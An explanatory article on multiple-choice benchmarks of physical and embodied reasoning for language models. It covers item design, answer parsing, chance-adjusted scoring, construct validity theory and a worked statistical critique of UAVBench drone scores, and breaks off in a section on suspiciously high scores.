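# Multiple-choice benchmarks for language models' physical and embodied reasoning: what they measure and where the format misleads

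## How physical reasoning is turned into multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice benchmarks of physical and embodied reasoning use questions with fixed answer options to test whether a language model understands the physical world well enough to help run a robot, drone or vehicle. "Embodied" describes systems that act through a body. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), by Google DeepMind's robotics team, defines embodied reasoning as the ability to ground objects and spatial concepts in the real world and combine those signals for use in robotics.

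The questions cover topics such as textbook mechanics, which object in a photograph is nearest the camera, and what a drone should do when its battery runs low. Some question sets use only text, while others require a vision-language model (VLM), which also takes images or video as input. Developers quote the percentage of correct choices as evidence of physical or spatial ability. Whether the score supports that claim depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the ability its makers say it measures.

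### The parts of an item

An item is one test question together with its answer options. Take an invented one. A drone has a 60 watt-hour (Wh) battery, must keep 20% of the charge in reserve and draws 240 watts while it hovers. How long may it hover? The reserve takes 12 Wh and leaves 48 Wh, which at 240 watts lasts a fifth of an hour, or 12 minutes. A test writer might offer these options:

| Option | Hover time | Calculation behind it |
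|---|---|---|
| A | 15 minutes | 60 ÷ 240 of an hour, ignoring the reserve |
| B | 12 minutes | 48 ÷ 240 of an hour |
| C | 18 minutes | 72 ÷ 240 of an hour, adding the 20% where it should come off |
| D | 3 minutes | 12 ÷ 240 of an hour, spending only the reserve |

Option B is the key, the option that the benchmark counts as correct. The other three are distractors. Each matches the result of a particular mistake, so a model that leaves out the reserve will find its wrong answer among the options. Distractors that don't match likely mistakes catch fewer errors, because a model can detect its mistake when its result isn't listed and try again.

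*UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) stores each of its 50,000 text questions about drones (UAVs, in the technical literature) as a record with seven fields: a description of the flight, a label for the kind of reasoning, the question, the options in order, the key, a rationale for the key and a code that helps to remove duplicates. A question may have up to 28 words, and an option must have fewer than 14. Exactly one option may be correct, and every distractor must look plausible while breaking at least one constraint that matters to the question. The flight scenarios behind these questions include the same battery rule as the invented item. The energy a drone uses, in joules, may not exceed (1 − *r*) × *E* × 3600, where *r* is the reserve fraction and *E* is the battery's capacity in watt-hours. For the invented drone, the limit is 172,800 joules, which it reaches after 720 seconds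 at 240 watts.

### From prompt to score

A testing program combines the question, the options and answering instructions into a prompt. It then extracts an option letter from the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of items.

The wording of the prompt can change a model's score. On ERQA, Google's 400-question test of embodied reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental scored 48.3% when it answered directly and 54.8% when instructed to reason step by step first, according to *Gemini Robotics*. The same change in prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 35.5% to 45.8%.

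Extracting the chosen letter from a model's reply can also introduce errors. The prompt in the *EmbSpatial-Bench* documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit, requires a last line with the word "ANSWER" and a letter. *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) requires models to output only the letter and uses pattern matching to find it. *PhyX* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets models reason at length, then uses a program that looks for a word such as "correct", "answer" or "option" and takes the next capital letter from A to D. In a reply such as "The correct approach is Bernoulli's equation, so C", the program would take the B in "Bernoulli". When direct matching fails, *PhyX* uses a second language model to judge the reply.

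If the scoring program cannot extract a letter from a reply, the result is a parsing failure, which usually counts as wrong even if the model had worked out the right answer. Tight length limits make such failures more likely. Ferrag and colleagues allowed each reply 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a model that starts with an explanation may run out of tokens before giving a letter.

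Random picking also earns a score above zero on a multiple-choice test. Its expected score, called the chance level, is the average of 1/*k* over items with *k* options, so it is 25% when every item has four options. In many sets, the number of options is different or varies. UAVBench's ethics items have seven options, so their chance level is about 14%. ERQA's items have at most four, and many have only two, typically yes or no. *ERQA plus*, the paper on a harder successor test, criticizes ERQA for these two-option items. If half the items in a set had two options and half had four, the chance level would be 37.5%, and a score of 50% would be only 12.5 points above it. Because raw accuracy can mislead in this way, some researchers rescale it so that the chance level becomes zero.

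### Three families of question set

Physics problems are the oldest kind of material. PhyX contains 3,000 of them, each with an image, across six fields from mechanics to modern physics. In one, a landscape architect plans an artificial waterfall 2.35 metres high, with water leaving the top channel at 1.70 metres per second. The task is to work out how fast the water should flow in a one-twelfth scale model. The options are 0.325, 0.120, 0.491 and 0.212 metres per second, and the correct answer is 0.491.

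For the stream to keep its shape, every distance must shrink by a factor of 12. The water's fall time is proportional to the square root of the height, so it shrinks by a factor of only √12, about 3.46. Speed is distance over time, so it also shrinks by a factor of 3.46, from 1.70 to 0.491. An obvious mistake is to divide the speed by 12, which gives 0.142. That number is not among the answer options, so a model that makes this mistake gets a hint that something is wrong.

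Questions about space and navigation form a second family, and they come with images or video. EmbSpatial-Bench has 3,640 of them, each with one picture from the viewpoint of someone standing in a room. They cover six relations: close, far, above, under, left and right. In one item, the model must choose which of a table, a towel, a door and a basket is closest to the viewer. The answer is the basket, which can't be worked out from the text alone, so in principle the model has to use the image. Other sets in this family cover routes, the path a robot arm should follow, or several views of one scene. In ERQA, 28% of the questions come with more than one image.

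The third family covers operating decisions, in which the model chooses what a machine should do next. One item in *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) involves a robot collecting produce in a supermarket. A video shows the robot holding an onion, and the model must pick the most plausible next subtask. Option A is to retrieve the onion from the shelf. Option B, the correct answer, is to put the onion into the plastic bag in the cart. Options C and D are both "None". The nominal chance level is 25% because there are four options, but a model that rules out C and D has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

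Many question sets that test decisions describe the situation in text instead of showing video. UAVBench, a large example, covers ten kinds of reasoning, including aerodynamics, path planning, airspace rules, energy management and ethical choices in emergencies. A text-only question can combine a fault, a gust and a no-fly zone in one short description, and models without vision can answer it. But it doesn't test perception, because the description states the wind speed and battery state, which a drone in flight has to get from its sensors.

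### Who writes the items, and why the format spread

For PhyX, Shen and colleagues recruited graduate students in science and engineering. The students favoured problems whose answers appeared separately from the question, to lower the risk that models had seen both together in training. They then wrote a multiple-choice version of each open question and an open version of each multiple-choice question. Google's team labelled all 400 ERQA questions by hand. Such manual work yields small sets. *Advancing MLLM-based UAV Image Understanding and Reasoning* (2026) describes a set of 1,500 questions about drone images that needed seven volunteers with backgrounds in computer vision. Even there, a language model proposed six distractors for an item, and the team kept three.

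Generating questions from templates is faster than writing them by hand. EmbSpatial-Bench creates its questions automatically from indoor scenes, some scanned from real buildings and others simulated. Because the scene data record where each object is, a program can work out which of four objects is nearest, fill in a standard question and mark the correct answer. People then checked the results. The method is mostly limited to questions with geometrical answers.

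Language models can write almost any kind of question, and at scale. In UAVBench, a model generates a flight scenario, then a short description of it, then a question with its options, correct answer and rationale. A program checks that the fields are complete and the options distinct, and if they are not, the model tries again up to three times. Yang and Fernando use GPT-4o to write questions, Gemini 3 Pro to mark each out of ten and list its faults, and GPT-4o again to revise them, before people assess the results. Human review led Dissanayake and colleagues to remove about 12% of the questions in their partly machine-written collection because they were trivial or did not fit the intended task.

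The clearest advantage of fixed options is easier grading, because a program only has to check a letter. With free text, it has to recognise that "12 minutes", "0.2 hours" and "720 s" are all correct answers to the drone question. Shen and colleagues use a language model to grade the open versions of their problems. It was more than 99% accurate in a trial on 200 examples, but grading each answer requires further model calls. Yang and Fernando grade open answers by semantic similarity, a score for how close two texts are in meaning. This works for paraphrases but poorly for quantities, since "15 minutes" and "12 minutes" are very similar texts.

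The multiple-choice format also puts every model on the same scale. Ferrag and colleagues could test 32 models from many companies on the same questions, and a toolkit such as EvalScope can run a benchmark with a single command. For a laboratory comparing successive versions of a model, these tests have advantages over trials with a physical robot because they cost little and always give the same reply the same score.

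### A short history

Embodied Question Answering, an early task from 2018, had no lettered options. It placed a software agent in a simulated house and made it move until it could see what it needed to answer. PIQA, from 2020, tests everyday physical common sense in text alone, and each question gives a practical goal and two proposed ways of reaching it, only one of which works. OpenEQA, from 2024, uses video and open answers, and people wrote its roughly 1,600 questions. Fixed options returned in 2025 with VSI-Bench and ERQA, which developers now quote widely. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number, such as the size of a room.

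Scores on VSI-Bench and ERQA have risen but remain below 100%. On VSI-Bench, *SpatialDuet* (2026) reports 64.07% for a pair of small models working together and up to 67.5% for larger models with extra training. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* reports 68.8% for SenseNova-SI, a family of models trained on eight million examples of spatial tasks. Biases in the questions let a model earn part of such a score without watching the video. On ERQA, the best result at launch was 54.8%, from Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental. The *ERQA Plus page* from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, lists 66.0% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) announced a newer Google model with the highest ERQA accuracy in Google's own comparison.

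### The same task as an open answer and as a flight

In the open-answer version of the drone question, the model is given the battery, the reserve and the power draw, and must produce "12 minutes" itself. It can no longer work backwards from the options or pick the right letter by luck. But it still has to do only one calculation, using supplied numbers that stay accurate.

In a simulator, the drone hovers for six minutes at 240 watts, using 24 of the 48 Wh it may spend. Then the wind picks up, and the motors draw 320 watts to hold position. At that rate the remaining 24 Wh last four and a half minutes, so the drone should land after ten and a half minutes in total. If it follows the test's correct answer and stays up for 12 minutes, it uses 56 Wh and ends with under 7% of its charge, a third of the required reserve. A simpler system that cannot do the calculation would pass by watching the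 gauge and landing at 20%.

This flight is a closed-loop test, in which each action affects the situation that follows. If the drone descends out of the wind, its power draw falls and it gains flying time. If it climbs, it may lose flying time. An open-loop test uses recorded situations, so the model's answers don't affect what it sees next. A tester could stop the log of the windy flight at minute eight and ask whether to land or continue. This question would be better than the original because the model would have to detect the higher power draw. But the recording stays the same whatever the model answers, so an early error never leads to a worse position from which it must recover. Nearly all multiple-choice items are open-loop in this sense, and most consist of a single moment.

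Flying also requires carrying out decisions, and one common design divides the work between two models. A VLM looks at the camera image and the instruments and decides to come home, and a vision-language-action model (VLA), usually built from a VLM, outputs the movements. Hansen and Xu describe Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a high-level planner that hands motor execution to whichever VLA the robot uses. Question sets mostly test the planner. A VLA can fail to execute a grip or a landing that the planner chose correctly, and a multiple-choice answer doesn't show that failure.

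Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a closed-loop test in which general language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task for five episodes and may keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. It is then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

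## What must hold before a score says anything about ability

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 85% on 400 multiple-choice questions about flight physics, and concludes that it understands flight. The developer has inferred an ability from 400 answers. A company that lets the model direct a drone also relies on a claim about how the model will behave when the drone is in the air. Psychologists have studied the inferences that connect such claims since the 1950s, in a field called validity theory.

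A tester can check whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation by giving both to the same pupils and comparing the results. No equally direct measure exists for anxiety, or for understanding flight. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called a quality with no accepted measure a construct, and argued that many findings must fit together before a test can count as a measure of it. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. A correlation of 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness supports the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims count against ambition.

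Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test. A score of 85% could support the claim that a model can answer exam questions about lift without supporting the claim that it understands flight.

### A chain of four inferences

The most widely used way to organise the evidence comes from Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The tester writes out every inference between the test-taker's performance and the final decision, then looks for evidence for each. Writers divide the chain differently. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) counts four inferences in Kane's version and adopts a longer one with six. Four are enough for the flight claim:

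| Inference | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|
| From replies to a score | The 85% is an accurate count of the model's correct choices |
| From these items to all such items | The model would score about 85% on other questions of the same kind |
| From items to an ability | It scores well because it can reason about flight |
| From the ability to conduct | With that ability, it will make good decisions during a flight |

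Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's account to machine learning and write the requirement as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. They repeat Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to block the crossing. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) makes the same point about scoring, the first step in the argument. If an automatic scoring system is biased, good evidence for the later steps cannot make up for it.

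### From replies to a score, and to other items

If the flight model chose correctly on 368 of the 400 questions (92%) but the scoring program could not read 28 of those correct replies, the reported score would be 85%. Wrong answer keys and lucky guesses also cause errors. With four options per item, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest at random also scores 85% on average. To support this first inference, the developer can compare a sample of replies with the answers the program extracted and have experts solve the items without seeing the key.

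The next inference is partly statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for it: the items are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from one population of items, and there are enough of them. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 85% on 400 items has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 81.5% to 88.5%. With 100 items, the interval widens to 78% to 92%.

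Related items provide less information than the same number of independent items. If the 400 questions came from 40 flight scenarios, and the model got either all ten questions about a scenario right or all ten wrong, the test would be equivalent to 40 independent items, and the margin would be about 11 points either way. The same formula gives tiny margins for machine-written sets with tens of thousands of items, but those margins apply only to further questions from the same generator.

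Items stop being independent of the model when it has seen them in training, or when developers have tuned successive models to the same test. The best check is a fresh set of questions written to the same specification. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe such a check on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, in which another team rebuilt the test set by following the original procedure. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models, so the team attributed it to subtle differences in how the images were collected rather than to tuning on the old test. The ImageNet scores were therefore better evidence of how the models ranked than of how accurate each one was, and the same might be true of flight-physics scores.

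### From items to an ability

Messick names two ways a test can mismeasure its construct. It can be too narrow, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Questions on lift and drag that omit gusts, icing and faulty sensors would underrepresent an understanding of flight. The score can also depend on things unrelated to the construct. Clues in the wording of the options, or textbook problems that a model has seen before, make a test too easy, while convoluted wording or a strict reply format makes it too hard. Messick expects both kinds of fault in every test, so a set of flight questions could both leave out gusts and give away answers.

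Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the developer claims about the model. Converting knots to metres per second has little to do with aerodynamics, so it should be left out if the developer claims only that the model knows aerodynamics. But the conversion is part of a pilot's job, and the test should probably include it if the claim is that the model can help fly an aircraft.

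Correlations with other tests are one kind of evidence that a score reflects an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria that go back to Cronbach and Meehl. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model of this treats each standardised score as λ × ability + remainder, where λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability. If the remainders are unrelated, two tests of the same ability with λ of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

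To test the flight claim, a researcher would give many models the 400 questions, a second flight test in another format, and a test on an unrelated subject, such as contract law. A high correlation between the two flight tests would support the claim only if their correlation with the law test were clearly lower. Otherwise, the flight score might reflect general knowledge or skill with exams. Newer models often improve at many things at once, which makes this condition harder to meet.

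Changing an item and checking whether the model's answer changes gives more direct evidence. If the reserve in the hover question rises from 20% to 40%, the correct answer falls from 12 minutes to 9. A model that calculates should switch its answer, while one that has memorised "12 minutes" may not.

### From the ability to conduct

A model that can reason about flight may still fail to notice that the wind has changed, or may notice too late. Evidence that a higher score predicts better flying therefore has to come from outside the question set. Researchers have the same models take the test and then direct flights, and check whether the higher-scoring models fly better.

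With such results, a user would not need the claim about understanding. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something useful. A drone company could likewise require 85% on the flight test because models above that mark had crashed less often in trials. But it could rely on that rule only in conditions similar to those of the trials. For a new aircraft or an unfamiliar kind of failure, nobody would know whether the correlation still held, and the company would again be relying on the model to have a general ability.

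The trials also need scrutiny. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the outcome used to judge a test is sometimes no more valid than the test. If every trial took place in calm air, a model that scored badly on questions about gusts could still fly perfectly, and the questions would predict its performance in wind better than the trials would.

When a score is used to make decisions, the consequences of errors also matter. Freiesleben and Zezulka require a decision rule to reflect utility, meaning how good or bad the outcomes are. Ordinary multiple-choice accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. In the hover question, "3 minutes" and "15 minutes" are equally wrong, although the first leads to an early landing and the second uses up the whole battery, including the reserve.

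### How much of this evidence benchmark makers provide

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how their makers handled construct validity. They searched 46,114 papers, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then made the final selection and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

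Nearly every paper that Bean and colleagues reviewed had at least one weakness. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. About 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Multiple choice was the only answer format in 18.5% of the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues describe the format as easy to score but open to gaming and seldom close to real use.

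Their eight recommendations cover most of the chain. Benchmark makers should:

- define the ability and say what the test leaves out;
- measure that ability and nothing else;
- choose items that represent the whole task;
- explain any reuse of older datasets;
- check whether models have seen the items in training;
- report statistical uncertainty;
- analyse the errors that models make;
- argue openly for the validity of the test.

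To keep formatting skill out of the score, Bean and colleagues suggest testing it separately, allowing retries and checking the program that reads the replies. They also explain that borrowed exam questions can mislead. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and success on them would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Flight questions taken from a written exam could have the same flaw.

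Bean and colleagues also apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Treating a score on flight questions as a measure of understanding flight is at least as large an inference.

The review leaves out benchmarks that need video, such as VSI-Bench, and those that companies release without peer review, such as ERQA. It records what benchmark makers reported, so a benchmark whose makers offered no evidence of validity may still be a good test.

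### What experience with human test-takers adds

Medical schools have long had to judge from exams how doctors will behave in practice. In 1990 the medical educator George Miller distinguished four levels of assessment: whether a doctor knows, knows how, shows how and does. For a drone, the first level is knowing that a headwind shortens the range, and the second is working out by how much. The third is bringing a simulated drone home against the wind, and the fourth is doing so on routine flights. Multiple-choice questions can assess the first two levels and a closed-loop test the third, but only operating records cover the fourth. *It does not have to be either or!*, a paper on assessing medical competence, follows Kane in treating the step from exam results to behaviour in practice as a separate inference.

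Employers use situational judgment tests, which closely resemble the operating-decision items in AI benchmarks. Each question describes a problem at work and lists several responses, and candidates pick the best one or the one they would most likely choose. A 2007 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel and colleagues found a positive but modest correlation between scores on these tests and job performance. People's choices between written actions therefore give some information about how they later act, but they leave most of the differences in job performance unexplained.

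We can't assume that finding holds for language models, because a correlation describes the group in which it was measured. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute of people, and Messick treats whether a score keeps its meaning in another population as an empirical question.

There are specific reasons to expect a written test to predict performance differently for models than for people. Nearly all candidates for a warehouse job can see a falling box and remember what happened a minute ago, so their test can leave these abilities out. A model may describe the right response to a gust of wind but be unable to detect one on video. People's answers also draw partly on the experience and habits that guide them at work, whereas a model may have learned its answer from a manual while a separate vision-language-action model with different training produces the movements. Models are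 also less independent of one another than job applicants are. Successive versions from one company share data and methods, so a correlation across 30 models may rest on far fewer separate cases.

The correlation could also be stronger in models than in people, because models do not get tired or nervous. The only way to find out is to compare models' answers with their actions.

### The case for static questions

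Some real decisions are choices from a short list. A drone with a failing motor can land at once, return to base or divert to a nearer site, and a planner that hands movement to a VLA may have to choose from a fixed menu of skills. For such a system, a multiple-choice item is a sample of the job. Cronbach and Meehl call this content validity, which the tester establishes by defining the full set of situations that matter and sampling from it systematically. Test answers are then much more direct evidence of how the system will behave than answers on a test of general understanding, provided that the options in the test match those the system will have.

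Static questions also separate a decision from its execution. When a drone crashes in a simulator, the cause may be a bad plan, a slow reply or an inaccurate controller. A question about what to do next tests only the plan. It can also present every model with the same rare emergency, whereas in a flight trial a model's earlier choices might mean it never faces that emergency.

Closed-loop tests have validity problems too. A simulator only approximates wind and battery behavior, and a system can perform differently in simulation than in the world, a difference engineers call the "sim-to-real gap". Messick writes that realistic simulations are especially prone to contextual clues, which can make a task easier or harder for irrelevant reasons. For instance, a model could learn that gusts in one simulator always come from the west.

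Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Static and Plugged*, make the most direct argument for static tests of robots. They observe that success in most tasks depends on a few moments, such as identifying the right object or gripping it in the right place, while the path between those moments can vary. A test can therefore keep still images of the critical moments and drop the rest. Their benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions for VLMs and 100 recorded tabletop tasks for VLAs, and they compare its cost with that of the alternatives:

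| | Static test | Simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0 | $100 to $1,000 | Over $10,000 |
| Set-up | Minutes | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
| Time per sample or task | About 0.1 seconds | About 10 seconds | About 10 seconds |

The zero does not include the processors that run the models, but a simulator test needs those too. The savings are large and let researchers compare many models across many situations.

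The questions can also expose weaknesses. The best VLM scored 88.7% on planning a task from its first image but only 53.1% on choosing the next step partway through. Some of that difference may come from the format, since the mid-task questions could have up to seven options, which makes a correct guess less likely.

There is much less evidence that static scores match behaviour. Xiao and colleagues had one VLA, Octo, perform 50 of the tabletop tasks on a real robot arm while people scored its success. The static score for each task measured how close Octo's predicted movements came to those of a human operator. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.63 for position, 0.62 for rotation and 0.73 for the gripper. The average correlation was 0.66, so the static scores account for about 44% (0.66 squared) of the variation in real success.

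Those correlations compare tasks within one model. They suggest that static scores can identify the tasks on which Octo does poorly, but not that a model with a higher static score will outperform one with a lower score. The trial also did not include multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues say that for such questions the gap between static and dynamic results "can often be negligible" because the decisions are discrete, but they report no test of this.

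Xiao and colleagues' method of choosing images also falls short of what they argue for. They took frames from between 50% and 75% of the way through a task for the mid-task questions and the first frame for the others, then used a model to filter out unsuitable images. None of these steps identifies the moment on which success depends, and the researchers leave automatic selection of such moments to future work. They told GPT-4o to write only questions that require the image, but one of the examples they gave it asks whether a gripper is most likely to damage a plate, tofu, fish or an egg. Most people could guess the answer, the egg, without a picture.

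The argument is even weaker for drones. Xiao and colleagues say that the path hardly matters except in navigation, and they validated their benchmark only on tabletop tasks. A drone's path affects its remaining battery charge, so a still image of the landing site omits part of what determines success.

Testers can also separate decisions from execution without offering answer options. In the question stage of Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues' *Embodied4C* (2025), a reference agent moves a simulated car, drone or robot arm through each scene, and every model gets the same views and answers the same 1,149 open questions. Each model then takes control itself in 58 separate tasks. Sohn and colleagues call the whole benchmark closed-loop, but its question stage is open-loop.

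They rejected multiple choice because models can exploit superficial patterns in the answers. Their alternative makes it harder to defend the first inference, from replies to a score. GPT-5 grades the free-text answers, and a numerical answer gets no credit if it is 1% off. On the hover question, "12.2 minutes" and "15 minutes" would both score zero.

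## Guessing baselines and answer keys, worked through on two drone benchmarks

An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it could come from guessing and how much it depends on which questions are in the test. Simple arithmetic can estimate both, but it can't detect wrong answers in the key, and language models now write many of the keys. Two text-only sets of drone questions, UAVBench and PhysAI-Bench, illustrate the uses and limits of this arithmetic.

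### The arithmetic

The chance level is the average of 1/*k* over the items, where *k* is the number of options an item has. If half the items have four options and half have seven, the chance level is (1/4 + 1/7) ÷ 2, or 19.6%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, 5.5, gives 18.2%, which is too low.

A program can beat random guessing without reading the questions if some letters are correct more often than others. The majority-answer baseline is the score from always choosing the most common correct letter, so if B is correct for 40% of the items, the baseline is 40%. Shuffling the options brings it down to about chance, but a program can also exploit the content of the options. If the correct option is usually the most cautious one, a program that always picks the most cautious option will score well in any order.

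The chance-adjusted score comes from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a model knows a share *s* of the answers and picks at random on the rest, where its probability of success is *c*. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

With four options, an accuracy of 85% becomes a chance-adjusted score of (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 80%. A negative score means the model did worse than random guessing. The formula treats each answer as either known or guessed at random from all the options, which is often wrong. A model that rules out two of the four options on every item and guesses between the other two has an expected accuracy of 50% and a chance-adjusted score of 33%, although it doesn't know a single answer.

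The standard error of an accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Each item counts as 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent items divides that variance by *n*. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Adjusting for chance multiplies this margin and the difference between two models' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't help to separate models with similar accuracies. With four options, a margin of 6 points becomes 8.

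The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²) if the models answered separate sets of items. If they answered the same items, as they nearly always do, the true standard error is usually smaller, because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Calculating it requires each model's result on each item.

### UAVBench's 50,000 items and 200-item scores

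The accuracies that Ferrag and colleagues report for UAVBench's ten styles of reasoning are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if each style had 200 items. That would make 2,000 items in total, which matches the "2k Validated" set that the project's repository offers beside the full 50,000 questions. The published scores are therefore probably based on 4% of the collection.

With 200 items and a chance level of 25%, some of the navigation scores work out as follows:

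| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval | Chance-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 81.5% | 76.1% to 86.9% | 75.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.0% | 66.8% to 79.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | 50.1% to 63.9% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 46.1% to 59.9% | 37.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 31.5% | 25.1% to 37.9% | 8.7% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.6% | −32.0% |

The last interval comes from an exact binomial calculation, because the usual formula is unreliable near zero. Qwen3 235B clearly did better than Llama 3.1 8B. The four-point gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a margin of error of about 10 points if the two results are independent, so these scores don't show which of the two models is better.

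Chance levels also affect comparisons between styles. Ferrag and colleagues conclude that ethical decisions remain a persistent weakness, but part of that apparent weakness comes from the longer list of options in ethics questions. Qwen3 235B scored 75.5% on ethics and 76.0% on policy and compliance. Ethics questions have seven options, so their chance level is only 14.3%. Adjusted for chance, the model's scores are 71.4% on ethics, 68.0% on policy and compliance, and 62.0% on energy management.

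Over all ten styles, the chance level is 23.9% if only the ethics style has seven options. The repository's sample item, which comes from the style that mixes several kinds of reasoning, also has seven options. If every item in that style does, the overall chance level falls to 22.9%.

Ferrag and colleagues rank the models by a "Balanced Style Score", which does not correct for guessing. It multiplies the geometric mean of the ten accuracies by 1 − *σ*/*ā*, where *ā* is their ordinary mean and *σ* their standard deviation. The second factor penalises models that do well in some styles and badly in others. Qwen3 235B has the best score, 0.74, but random picking would score about 0.20. The penalty also depends on the questions. Almost every model scores much higher on the security questions than on the energy questions, and this difference in difficulty raises *σ* even for a model with no specialism.

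### When a score is too low to be guesswork

Nemotron Nano 9B V2 answered 2 of 200 navigation questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 50 right, and 95% of random guessers would get between 38 and 62. The probability of a random guesser getting two or fewer right is less than one in a billion trillion.

A score of 1% probably reflects replies that contained no letter the scoring program could read, rather than weak reasoning. A model that understands nothing about navigation but answers every question with a letter should score near 25%. To score 1%, it would have to either recognise the key and avoid it or fall for a distractor on nearly every item.

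A model that starts with an explanation could easily reach the limit of 16 tokens per reply before giving an answer the program can read. If the program can read a share *f* of the replies, and the model is right on a share *a* of those, its reported accuracy is *f* × *a*. A score of 1.0% could mean that 4% of the replies were readable and the model got 25% of them right by guessing, or that 1.4% were readable and it got 70% of them right. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the score about *a*, which the test is supposed to measure.

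Ferrag and colleagues' own table makes it hard to accept their interpretation of the scores of Nemotron Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which got 4.5% on navigation. They interpret these scores as "limited generalization to grounded physical reasoning", and elsewhere say both models have minimal capacity. On the same items, LFM 2, with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 65.0% and Llama 3.2 3B 54.0%. Qwen 2.5 7B, an older and much smaller model from the company that makes Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 60.5%.

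Parsing failure is still an inference, because Ferrag and colleagues published no parsing rates for UAVBench. They allowed up to five retries when a model failed, but they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so a retry would tend to reproduce the same unfinished sentence. However, Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, which Microsoft trained to reason at length, scored 76.5% on navigation under the same limit, so the limit did not make every model of this kind fail.

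Later work by some of the same researchers supports the inference. In *PhysAI-Bench*, Ferrag, Debbah and colleagues (2026) did publish parsing rates from their tuning stage. The program could read between 14% and 62% of the replies from NVIDIA's newer Nemotron 3 models, and they say this largely explains the models' poor scores.

Parsing failures are harder to spot when a score stays above chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model of the same generation, by 20 points on navigation, 21.5 on energy and 4 on security. If Sonnet was exactly as accurate as Haiku whenever it gave a readable answer, then 27% of its navigation replies, 34% of its energy replies and 4% of its security replies would have been unreadable. That pattern would make sense if Sonnet tended to start explaining when a question called for a calculation, but Sonnet might also have chosen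 worse answers. Checking the raw replies would take minutes and show which explanation is right. Anyone who publishes scores like these should also publish the share of unreadable replies.

### When a score is suspiciously high

On UAVBench's security questions, which cover threats such as jamming and false GPS signals, Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 87.5%, or 83% after adjustment for chance. It scored 43.5% on policy and compliance, or 25% after adjustment. Qwen3 235B, which has nearly 80 times as many parameters, scored 32.5 points higher on policy but only 9 points higher on security.

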